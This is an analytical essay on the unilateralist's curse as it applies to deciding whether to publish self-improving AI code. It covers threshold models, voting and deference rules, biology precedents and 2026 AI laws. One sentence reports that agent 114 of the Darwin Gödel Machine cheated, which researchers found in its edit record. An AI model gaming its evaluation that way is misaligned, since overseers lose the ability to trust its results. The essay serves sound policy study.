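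Withholding a program also does less good if somebody else is about to publish an equivalent. Suppose a program would cause the same amount of harm in each of the next ten years, and a substitute will appear in six months. Publishing the program now adds only six months of harm, a twentieth of the total. If the substitute would appear in six days, as OpenEvolve did after AlphaEvolve's announcement, publishing now would add very little harm.

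The delay may not be the same for everyone. Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers would take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders about 1.43 years. Under his assumptions, the chance of having one after a year is 61% for an attacker and 50% for a defender. Releasing the model therefore helps the average defender more than the average attacker, if it is equally useful to both. But it helps amateurs most, because they would otherwise have almost no chance of getting one. Source code is probably easier to rebuild than a model, so the delays would be shorter.

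A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of new AI models to attackers and defenders, and finds that early access for defenders was chosen in 80% to 95% of simulations. But the defenders have to work quickly. Commey calculates the chance that a defender with early access will put protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. The chance is only 11% if the defender takes two years on average, attackers take three months and the public release comes after a year. It rises to 70% under his baseline assumptions for both sides, in which the defender takes about five months.

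A holder who expects someone else to publish should have evidence for that expectation. With V* = −1 and four other holders who each act on their own estimate, the chance that at least one of them publishes is only 49.9%. If all five publish because they assume a release is inevitable, each will seem to have been right, even if none of them would have published otherwise.

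## How cautious each holder should be when acting alone

A holder can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Their decision to publish the program makes much difference only if every other holder keeps it private, and the others would probably do that because they judged release less favourably. A careful holder therefore works out what release is worth on the assumption that their own estimate is the highest.

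Careful bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it less. Similarly, a holder can decide whether to release the code by assuming that every other holder has chosen not to. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this as one way to follow their principle of conformity, the proposal that people who can each act alone should do so less often, by just enough to remove the group's bias.

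### The optimal threshold

How much less often depends on the number of holders. In the example that Bostrom and colleagues work out, the true values of programs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half of all programs are harmful. Each holder's estimate adds an independent error with the same spread. Everyone knows these facts and the number of holders, and everyone publishes only if their estimate is above the same threshold, T. The best threshold is the one at which a holder breaks even:

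E(V* | own estimate is T and all the others are below T) = 0

It is 0 for a single holder, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

When one of four holders estimates a program's value at exactly 1, the expected true value based on that estimate alone is about 0.5, because estimates are noisy and the average program is worth nothing. If the holder also assumes that the other three estimates were all below 1, the expected value falls to about zero. If the holder's own estimate were any lower, publishing would do more harm than good on average.

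Under the same assumptions, the threshold for ten holders is about 1.5. The table shows what happens to a program worth −1 and a program worth +1 if every holder uses the right threshold.

| Holders | Threshold | Harmful program released, no correction | Harmful program released, with threshold | Good program missed, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
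| 4 | 1 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82.2% | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Ten cautious holders, each releasing a program only if it looks very good to them, are less likely than a single holder to release a harmful program or withhold a good one, even if they don't communicate. This is because a good program usually looks very good to at least one of the ten, while a harmful program rarely looks that good to any of them.

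The thresholds depend on how valuable programs usually are. If the average program were worth +1, four holders would need a threshold of only about 0.56. Someone who thinks that publishing research code nearly always does good can accept the argument and still publish more readily than someone who thinks it does harm about as often as good.

### Why following your own judgement is not an equilibrium

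*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a simpler model to show that rational holders wouldn't just follow their own judgement. The model comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A single juror can prevent a conviction whatever the others think, just as a single holder can release a program. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the unanimity rule can make both kinds of wrong verdict likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. A juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted guilty, so a juror with doubts has reason to distrust those doubts.

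In the version for holders, a program is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each of n holders gets a favourable or unfavourable signal, which could be the result of a private test and is correct with probability p. The holders all want the same outcome, and for now releasing a harmful program is exactly as bad as withholding a good one.

Suppose there are 15 holders with 75% accurate signals, and everyone plans to publish if their signal is favourable. One holder gets a favourable signal. Publishing makes a difference only if the other 14 all got unfavourable ones. One of those cancels the favourable signal, and each of the remaining 13 divides the odds that the program is good by three. The chance that it is good is then

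1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)) = 1/(1 + 3^13)

or about one in 1.6 million, so the holder shouldn't publish. With three or more holders the chance is always below one half. "Everyone follows their own signal" is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody could improve on by changing theirs alone.

But "nobody ever publishes" isn't an equilibrium either. If the others stay silent whatever their signals, a holder learns nothing from their silence. A holder with a favourable signal then has only that signal to go on, and since it is right 75% of the time, they should publish. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore looks for an equilibrium in which a holder with a favourable signal publishes with some probability r, and a holder with an unfavourable one never does.

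1. If the program is good, another holder gets a favourable signal with probability p and then publishes with probability r. They stay silent with probability 1 − pr.
2. If the program is harmful, they stay silent with probability 1 − (1 − p)r.
3. For a holder with a favourable signal, the odds that the program is good, given that all the others are silent, are

p/(1 − p) × [(1 − pr)/(1 − (1 − p)r)]^(n − 1)

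4. A holder will randomise only if publishing and staying silent are equally good, so these odds must equal 1.

With p = 0.75 and n = 15, the part in square brackets must equal 3^(−1/14), or about 0.925. That gives r ≈ 0.145, so a holder with a favourable signal publishes about 15% of the time.

At least one holder then releases a harmful program about 43% of the time, compared with 98.7% if they all follow their signals. But they also miss a good program about 18% of the time, which would almost never happen if they all followed their signals. Adding holders hardly changes the two error rates, which level off at about 42% and 19% as the number of holders grows without limit.

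This is a big improvement on no correction, but *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* calls the results "still rather lousy". Averaged over good and harmful programs, the 15 holders make the wrong decision about 30% of the time, while a single holder following a single signal would be wrong only 25% of the time.

Extra holders helped in the bell-curve example because a holder there can occasionally get an extremely high estimate, and the group can wait for one. Here no holder can be more than 75% sure from their own test, so the group has no such estimate to wait for. Whether a large group can manage the curse without communicating depends on whether any holder can get really convincing evidence.

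### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a harmful release is worse than missing a good one, a holder needs more confidence before publishing. Write q for the confidence required. In step 4, the odds must then equal q/(1 − q) instead of 1. For the same 15 holders, this gives:

| Badness of a harmful release compared with a missed good one | Confidence required | Favourable signal leads to release | Harmful program released | Good program missed |
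|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 15% | 43% | 18% |
| Twice as bad | 67% | 6% | 19% | 52% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% | never | never | always |

In the bottom row, nobody publishes, and a lone holder wouldn't either, because a favourable signal on its own makes a holder only 75% sure that the program is good. This wastes considerable value when the program is good, since the 15 holders would reach 90% confidence about 94% of the time if they pooled their signals.

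When missing a good program is a worse mistake than releasing a bad one, the correction for the curse can disappear. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes three holders with 60% accurate signals who need only 10% confidence that a program is good to publish it. If one holder's signal is favourable and the other two are unfavourable, the chance that the program is good is still 40%, so each should publish whenever their own signal is favourable. Someone who believes that withholding code does great harm may be reasoning this way, in which case they disagree with a cautious holder about the stakes.

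### The best rule that everyone can share

Armstrong proved in his 2012 technical report that if the holders are identical, the best strategy they can all adopt is an equilibrium, so no holder can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. To count as identical, they must want the same things, be equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and be unable to communicate. Agreements to limit pollution or fishing, by contrast, often give each member a reason to break them even though they are good for the group.

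Because the holders are interchangeable, a small change by one of fifteen has the same effect as all fifteen making a fifteenth of that change. If the shared strategy is the best one, a small change by everyone can't help, so a small change by one holder can't either. The expected result is a straight-line function of any single holder's probabilities, so large changes by that holder don't help.

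The theorem also implies that if the best shared strategy involves chance, one holder can alter their probabilities without changing the expected result. In the example with 15 holders, one with a favourable signal could publish every time instead of 15% of the time, and the average outcome would be the same as long as the other 14 kept to 15%. Holders therefore have no reason either to break the rule or to keep it. If all 15 notice this and publish whenever their signal is favourable, the risk of a harmful release goes back to 98.7%. A threshold for a finely graded estimate is more stable, because only a holder whose estimate is exactly on the threshold is indifferent.

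Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved a similar result for games in which all players receive the same payoff. They showed that the result still holds when the payoff changes slightly. This matters because real holders never want exactly the same thing. They also identified broad classes of games in which a shared strategy that involves chance is unstable if several players change their strategies together, each in a different way.

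Armstrong likewise notes that holders might do better if somebody could give them different roles. In the example with 15 holders, if one follows their own signal and the other 14 never publish, the group is wrong 25% of the time instead of 30%. But the holders have to agree on who decides, which they can't do if they can't communicate or don't know that the others exist.

### What a holder of self-improving code doesn't know

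Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often apply the full correction. It takes more calculation than people can manage, and the value of a real action is rarely a single number. A holder of self-improving code also lacks several of the facts needed for the calculation.

To set a threshold, each holder must estimate how many holders there are. If ten holders each believe there are only two, they use a threshold of 0.54 and release a program worth −1 about 47% of the time, when the right threshold would have kept the risk to 6%. If two holders believe there are ten, they fail to release a program worth +1 about 48% of the time instead of 10%. Smaller errors do less damage. Twenty holders who think there are ten release the harmful program about 12% of the time, compared with 96.8% if they make no correction. A holder who can tell whether there are a handful of other holders or a few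 dozen gets most of the benefit of the correction.

Deciding whom to count is harder. The correction treats other people's silence as a judgement that release would be harmful, but silence can have other causes. Google kept AlphaEvolve's code private and sold access to it, which may have been more for business reasons than because of danger. Other possible holders haven't built the program yet, or have built it and never thought about publishing, so their silence is no evidence about its value. A holder should count the people who have examined something similar and would have published it if they had thought release was worthwhile, who may be far fewer than the people who could write it.

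Holders also don't know how accurate their tests are. Suppose a harmful release is four times as bad as missing a good one, so that publishing requires 80% confidence. Fifteen holders with 75% accurate tests should never publish. If they mistakenly believe their tests are 90% accurate, they follow the equilibrium strategy for 90% accuracy and release a harmful program about 23% of the time. Holders could realistically make this mistake with programs that edit themselves, because a test that works very well on today's version may be a poor guide to later versions.

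The correction suits holders who have examined the program in different ways. If they all ran the same test, the others' silence adds little to what a holder already knows. In the extreme case where ten holders have identical estimates, no correction is needed. A threshold of 1.5 would then make them miss a program worth +1 about 69% of the time, compared with 15.9% with no threshold.

How cautious a holder should be also depends on whether the others are correcting for the curse. If nine of ten holders publish whenever their estimate is above zero and only the tenth uses a threshold of 1.5, the risk of releasing the program worth −1 falls only from 82% to 79%. The tenth should still be cautious, even more so than if the others were cautious too, because silence from nine people who would have published on any estimate above zero is stronger evidence against the program than silence from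 nine cautious people. But if the others are so cautious that they would never publish anything, their silence is uninformative and the tenth should trust their own estimate.

All these calculations assume that it doesn't matter who makes the release. It does matter in the race Tan models, where each developer trusts its own safety measures more than its rivals'. The worse the catastrophe they fear, the more willing, not less, each developer becomes to deploy first. This reasoning is weaker for source code, because publishing a safer version doesn't stop a rival from publishing a less safe one.

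In his 2016 reply, Armstrong thought that large technology companies had the most reason to correct for the curse, because they can give a product to so many people at once that regulators can't easily take it back. Smaller companies, he thought, could worry less. That distinction is weaker for published code, because a program two students upload is available to as many people as one from Google.

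### Whether people make the correction

Experiments with juries suggest that people can at least partly reason about when their vote matters. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people into groups of three or six and gave each a private clue about which of two decisions was correct. When the equivalent of a conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction voted for it even though their clue pointed to innocence. The theory roughly predicts this behavior, though according to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, it predicted the groups' final decisions less well.

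A later study, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, used larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt. It adds to the evidence that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model implies. People also seem able to vote strategically without being told how accurate their information is. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) withheld the accuracy figures and found strategic voting much like that in earlier experiments. This is mildly encouraging for holders who can't quantify the accuracy of their tests.

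Experience may also help. The bidders in Holt and Sherman's experiments overlooked what other people's choices revealed. But *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions. Those firms had money at stake and could learn from previous auctions, whereas a research group deciding whether to publish a self-improving program may face the choice only once and might never find out whether it chose well.

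*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test. Its eight main experiments, with 1,518 people, studied situations in which anyone can impose an outcome and everyone has the same goal but different information. Members of the public played games for money, while elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers responded to imagined scenarios. Overall, people imposed outcomes too often. They often imposed one that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But sometimes they declined to impose an outcome that looked desirable, because they were reluctant to bear sole responsibility for a bad result.

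Lewis and colleagues found that this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions fit a dangerous program held by three or four laboratories better than one whose design is public. AI researchers may also respond to a scenario differently from how they would act with their own code, when a publication and two years of work depend on the decision.

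One of the games shows how the problem grows with the size of the group. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private clue and is told how likely the clue is to be right, from 51% to 100%. Kunal Baldava (2025) simulated the game using formulas fitted to Lewis and colleagues' data. With a prize of one cent, simulated players in groups of three insist on B when they are about 76% sure on average, close to the best threshold of about 75%. In groups of fifty, they insist on B when they are about 77% sure, although the best threshold is about 97%.

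The figures are second-hand and the formulas are approximate, but the gap is too large for either to explain it. If all fifty members used a threshold of 77%, the group would open box B about 93% of the time when the prize was in A. With a threshold of 97%, it would do so less than 5% of the time, and would miss a prize in B about as rarely. People chose almost the ideal level of caution for a group of three, but barely adjusted it for a group of fifty.

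## Rules for deferring to others before a release

Holders who can't work out on their own how cautious to be can agree to let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity covers both approaches. It applies to anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation", where each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome whatever the others do. Such a person should become less likely to act alone, or to block the others alone, by as much as "*ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse".

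"Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows the outcome. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the members' ability to act alone no longer makes the group act too often or too rarely on average. Ordinary mistakes can still happen under such a policy, since even a single holder, who faces no curse, releases a program worth −1 about 15.9% of the time.

Instead of setting a private threshold, a holder can follow the principle by adopting a deference rule, which leaves the decision to a group, an institution or a designated person, whatever the holder privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A holder who loses a vote can still believe the others are wrong and argue for a second vote, but keeps the code private in the meantime.

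A holder can have good reason to act against their own judgement for the common good, though this may seem odd. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. On Raz's view, someone has authority over you if following their directives would lead you to do what you have reason to do more reliably than following your own judgement would. By this standard, a holder who is right 75% of the time has reason to obey a procedure that is right 98% of the time.

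The table compares procedures for the 15 holders in the earlier example. Each holder has an independent signal that is right 75% of the time, and the program is equally likely to be good or harmful.

| Procedure | Harmful program released | Good program missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | practically never |
| Each uses the best private strategy | 43% | 18% |
| One designated holder decides | 25% | 25% |
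| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Majority vote, but one holder ignores a "no" | 26% | 1% |

The vote does so well because it uses all 15 signals, so each holder needs to form an independent judgment ("defy in thought"). If everyone echoed the first person to speak, the vote would be wrong 25% of the time. Holders should therefore write down their verdicts before they hear anyone else's.

### Sharing the evidence

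The simplest way to settle a disagreement is for the holders to share their data and reasoning. If they end up with the same estimate, no holder is more optimistic than the rest and the curse disappears. Suppose a program is worth −1, and its five holders average their estimates and release it only if the average is above zero. They would release it about 1.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% if each acts alone.

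To discuss a release, the holders of the code have to know who the others are, and the discussion takes time. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree about a project's value after they have all heard the relevant facts, and that whether to disclose the information may itself be in dispute.

Sharing evidence about self-improving code can also spread the ability to build it, which is a serious problem. The best evidence about such a program is its record of edits, which researchers used to discover that agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine had cheated. But the same record shows how the program improved itself. A holder who sends it to nine other groups gives them much of the method and may turn some of them into new holders.

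Holders could share only their conclusions. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs can't disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. In principle, ten groups could reach agreement by exchanging probabilities without sharing any files. But real researchers start with different beliefs about how dangerous AI is and how much good openness does, so exchanging probabilities probably won't bring them to full agreement.

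If the five holders share only a yes or no vote and follow the majority, they release the harmful program about 3% of the time, which is nearly as good as averaging their full estimates. A vote reveals very little about how the program works, but asking for one reveals that the program exists.

### Letting one holder decide

The group can also let one member decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule: the tallest person able to act does so if they think it would be good, and nobody else acts. The rule lifts the curse because adding holders doesn't change the risk of releasing a harmful program, which is 25% with either 15 holders or 1,500.

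A rule that lets the tallest holder decide ignores what the other holders know and doesn't protect against the tallest holder's mistakes. It is also very unlikely to be widely adopted.

For code, a more natural choice is the team that wrote the program first, since everyone can identify it. But that team may overrate its own work. If its estimates average one unit too high, it will publish a program worth −1 half the time instead of 15.9% of the time. A respected researcher with no stake in the program, or anyone with a more accurate test, would be a better choice. Letting the most eager volunteer decide would recreate the unilateralist's curse.

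For a deferral rule to work, people who rebuild a program also have to accept that someone else's decision covers their version. Codelion, who wrote OpenEvolve as a substitute for AlphaEvolve, had no obvious reason to think Google DeepMind should decide whether to release a separately written program. Under the silly rule that the tallest holder of a program decides, a person who regards their program as new always gets to decide, because they see themselves as its only holder.

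### Holding a vote

Under Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule, each holder of the code should promote a majority vote among those able to release it. If the vote takes place, they should obey the result and encourage others to do the same. The result depends on the middle estimate of the release's value, so a wildly optimistic holder has no more influence than a mildly optimistic one.

A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues cite results showing that the voters' average accuracy only needs to exceed 50%, and that a certain amount of correlation between votes does no damage. Stronger correlation makes the majority less reliable. If all 15 holders rely on the same test one time in five, and that test is still right 75% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time overall, compared with 1.7% when the votes are always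 independent.

The holders can also require more than a bare majority. If releasing a harmful program is nine times as bad as withholding a good one, they need 90% confidence that a program is good, which takes nine favourable signals out of 15 instead of eight. Under that rule they release 0.4% of harmful programs and withhold 5.7% of good ones. Holders with the same priorities who couldn't communicate would never publish anything, so voting also lets them release good programs they would otherwise withhold.

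The obvious weakness of a vote is that a holder can refuse to follow the result. If 14 of the 15 obey and one publishes whenever their own signal is favourable, the risk of a harmful release rises from 1.7% to about 26%. A holder whom nobody knew to invite has the same effect. This is a big problem for self-improving code, because the holders include people who could write the program after reading about it.

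### Imagining a vote

Holders who can't communicate could instead release the program only if they judge that a majority of those able to release it would approve. If everyone predicts the others' views accurately, this rule works as well as a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues expect it to help somewhat even when the predictions are poor, as long as the most optimistic holders realise they are unusually optimistic.

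A holder may have no way to realise this. In the example with 15 holders, a holder with a favourable signal thinks there is a 75% chance that the program is good. If it is good, most of the others probably have favourable signals too, so the holder also thinks there is about a 75% chance that a majority would approve, and publishes. Every other holder with a favourable signal reasons the same way, so a harmful program is released 98.7% of the time, the same rate as without the rule.

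To apply the rule, a holder needs some evidence about what other people think. If the holder learns that just two of the others got unfavourable signals, the chance that the program is good falls to 25%, and the holder should expect to lose the vote. The others' silence can also be evidence of unfavourable signals if it reflects a decision not to publish. For a coding agent much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a holder can look at what earlier teams did and reasonably expect approval. For a much more capable program there may be no such record, so a holder should ask a few people before imagining what everyone would say.

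### Existing institutions and the most permissive country

Holders may not need to invent a procedure if an institution already has one. Bostrom and colleagues propose deferring to existing laws or customs if universal deference to them would lift the curse. Many laws would not, such as one that lets each company decide for itself. Institutions can also be biased.

The advantage of deferring to institutions is that people already accept many of them, and a programmer can obey a law without knowing who else holds the code. But countries' laws generally apply only within their borders, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to them can create a new unilateralist situation between countries, in which the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

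Suppose regulators in twenty countries evaluate a program whose true value is −1, and each makes errors half as large as the holders'. A single regulator would approve it 2.3% of the time, but at least one of the twenty would do so 36.9% of the time. A programmer in a country that approved it could then upload it legally, and people in the other nineteen could download it. Even with their smaller errors, the twenty regulators are together more likely to allow the release than one holder deciding alone.

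One country acting alone can also do good. Rendall and colleagues describe a flipside of the curse, in which a single state finds ways to handle the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and shares them with other states, which then adopt them. For example, a country could publish a reliable test for goal drift without anyone's permission, and this would reduce every other regulator's errors.

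Bostrom and colleagues suggest a combination of rules that depends on which laws exist and how easily people can communicate. Holders of the code could obey a suitable law where there is one, vote if they know each other, and otherwise try to predict what the other holders would decide.

### Who should vote

Both voting rules count only the people who could release the program. These people are often fairly easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only them can skew the vote, because it leaves out some people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and so never developed the ability to release the program.

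Suppose 30 research groups consider building a self-improving program whose release would be worth −1, and each builds it only if it expects release to do good. On average about five of them will build it. If those five then vote on whether to publish, they will agree unanimously, because the 25 groups that thought release harmful didn't build the program and so won't have a vote.

The builders might change their minds once they have a working program to study. If each of the five got a completely new and independent estimate and voted on that alone, they would approve the harmful program only about 3% of the time. Real builders probably fall between this case and keeping their original judgment, since they learn a lot from building the program but don't want their work to be wasted.

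Another rule lets everyone who is competent to judge take part. This brings the sceptics back into the vote, and it can work even if outsiders know less than the holders. A majority of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time is wrong about 2% of the time, about as often as a majority of 15 holders who are each right 75% of the time. But if the outsiders are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they have all read the same misleading news story, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as competent, and that decision may determine the result.

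Outsiders may also be unable to judge a release without learning the secret. The 2013 working paper gives the example of a few HIV experts who know how to make the virus spread through the air. They can't explain this to a wider electorate without releasing the information. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine others knew the secret and ask whether those people would vote to release it in the real world, where it is still secret. For code, a more practical option is to show outsiders test results without revealing how the program produced them, although they then have to trust whoever ran the tests.

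The strongest moral case is for including everyone affected in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to act approve, but almost all of the millions who would live with the result are opposed. A two-to-one vote among those three seems a poor reason to go ahead. Self-improving code might affect most of the world, so in practice governments would have to represent the people affected.

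There is also an argument for excluding some holders of the code from the vote. If five countries can each cool the planet and one says it will go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably refuse to let it vote, because they are giving up some of their freedom to decide and it isn't. Excluding it also gives other countries a reason to promise to obey the result. But exclusion doesn't stop the fifth country from acting, and an excluded holder could still release the code.

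The choice of voters also affects who gains power. The working paper notes that the principle of conformity helps groups that are already powerful coordinate, and gives the example of mafia bosses who hold a cartel together by each deferring to the rest. A vote among the five largest AI companies could keep a dangerous program private, but it could also keep a useful one from their competitors. Including voters from outside the companies makes the second outcome less likely.

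### Two precedents from biology

Scientists have sometimes deferred to each other without a law requiring it. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on the conditions under which the research should go ahead.

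The moratorium lasted less than a year and ended in a meeting, so optimists had to give up much less than they would have under permanent secrecy. A holder who is sure that publishing a program would do good might agree to wait eight months for a decision, even if they would never agree to delete the code.

The microbiologists also had an easier task in some ways. They paused the research itself, which needed a laboratory, and colleagues would probably have noticed if someone had carried on. Testing every agent in one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheaper runs cost at most about $400, and anyone could do that at home without telling anybody. A moratorium on publication would be easier to check because any breach would be public, but by then it would be too late to prevent the release.

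The second precedent is a 2003 agreement among a group of scientific journals to screen submissions for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish it. The agreement followed two studies published in 2001 and 2002, one of an altered mousepox virus that overcame mice's resistance and the other on building poliovirus from chemicals. Some people thought the papers could help someone make biological weapons.

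The agreement had no legal force, and Bostrom and colleagues say only that it may have helped to lift the curse. They add in their working paper that the procedure came into use after two later studies showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. *Nature* and *Science* published those studies in 2012, after a long public argument. Screening therefore delayed the information more than it suppressed it. This doesn't prove that the screening failed, since publication may have been the right decision.

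Journals could do this because scientists needed them to reach an audience and earn credit. Programmers can publish code without a journal, but someone who writes a self-improving program may still want a paper at a good conference, which gives the conference some influence over them.

### Practical forms for code

A holder could send the program to an outside reviewer and publish only if the reviewer agrees. This works better if all the holders use the same reviewer. Suppose ten holders have a program worth −1, and reviewers make independent errors of the same size as the holders' own. The chance that at least one holder releases the program is about 22% if each uses a different reviewer and about 13% if they share one. With twenty holders, the figures are 40% and 15%.

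A shared reviewer keeps the risk below 15.9% however many holders there are, because that is the chance that the reviewer makes the mistake. With separate reviewers, the risk rises as the group grows, and it rises faster if a holder who is refused can ask someone else. The drawback of sharing is that one pessimistic reviewer can block everyone. The shared reviewer would reject a program worth +1 about 16% of the time, while at least one of ten separate reviewers would almost certainly approve it.

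Some official review schemes now exist for AI models. An order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. New York has also launched a centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate the safety of advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre could act as a shared reviewer for self-improving code, but its announced work is with the companies that build the models.

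Staged access lets a holder spread the release decision over several months. In the first stage, outside researchers could run the loop for 20 rounds on the holder's own machines, without taking copies, and test the descendants as well as the first version. If the tests went well, the holder could allow longer runs, then runs with a stronger model, and only then publish the code. Staging is more useful for self-improving code than for ordinary software because it produces evidence about later versions that nobody had at the start. The tests can't show what the program will do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

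Machine-learning conferences often encourage authors to publish code so that others can check the results. For a program that rewrites itself, a conference could give the same credit to authors who let its reviewers run the code on a hosted machine. Authors would then not need to publish the code to improve their chances of acceptance.

Websites that host code can refuse a program or take it down, which makes it harder to find and may stop casual users. But there are many such sites, and the programmer needs only one to accept it, so the hosts are in a unilateralist situation too. A host that waits for complaints will usually act only after people have made copies.

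A licence can forbid particular uses, such as running the program without a sandbox. Like the licence reported for HyperAgents, such a licence would restrict companies more than hobbyists, because the releaser can enforce it only against users they can find. It would still be useful, since companies have most of the computing power. But it wouldn't be an open-source licence, so some developers would refuse to use it.

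The companies that provide the underlying models can also set conditions, such as requiring customers to get approval before running a loop that edits its own code. Unlike a reviewer or a conference, a provider keeps its influence after the release, including over every later version that still calls its model. But its conditions don't cover programs that run on downloaded models, and other users can switch to the provider with the loosest conditions.

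### Whether current law reaches a small group

A small group that publishes self-improving code falls outside most of the new AI laws, because these laws cover people who train very large models. New York's RAISE Act, finalized in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

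A group that hasn't trained a model is exempt from New York's RAISE Act. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents involved no training, since both left their models fixed and edited the scaffold. Some academic research at New York colleges and universities is also exempt. Having little money doesn't exempt a group. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that frontier developers of any size must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Being in another state or country doesn't help much either, since the Act covers models that operate in New York.

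Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same limits of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to New York's and California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the operation count includes the original training run and any material modifications to an earlier foundation model. This could affect a group that retrains a very large downloaded model, but not one that only changes the code around it.

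Only a handful of models are above the limit so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These laws will therefore cover more developers without any change to the wording, but they will still apply only to developers of models.

The laws may affect published scaffolds indirectly. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. According to Mondaq, the definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. If someone connects a published scaffold to a commercial model and the combination causes a disaster, the company behind the model may be held responsible. That gives the company a reason to set conditions on self-improving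 loops, even though the law places no duties on the people who publish them.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has much the same result, but by exempting most AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, but a scaffold that calls somebody else's model isn't such a model. A program with a non-commercial licence, like the one reported for HyperAgents, may not qualify as open source under the Act, although the Act separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

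The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers even fewer people. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to have internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts the code for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents.

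Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own, which is the weaker arrangement in the ten-holder example. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually cover code releases if the companies wanted.

### Proposals that name self-improvement

Several American proposals from 2026 mention AI systems that improve themselves. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill under which developers of designated models would report dangerous discoveries to the Department of Commerce within seven days. If the evidence showed that a model could autonomously improve itself, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders.

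In August, two members of the House introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, federal evaluators would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own and could ask companies how much of their development work goes ahead without human review. Participation would remain voluntary. In October, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

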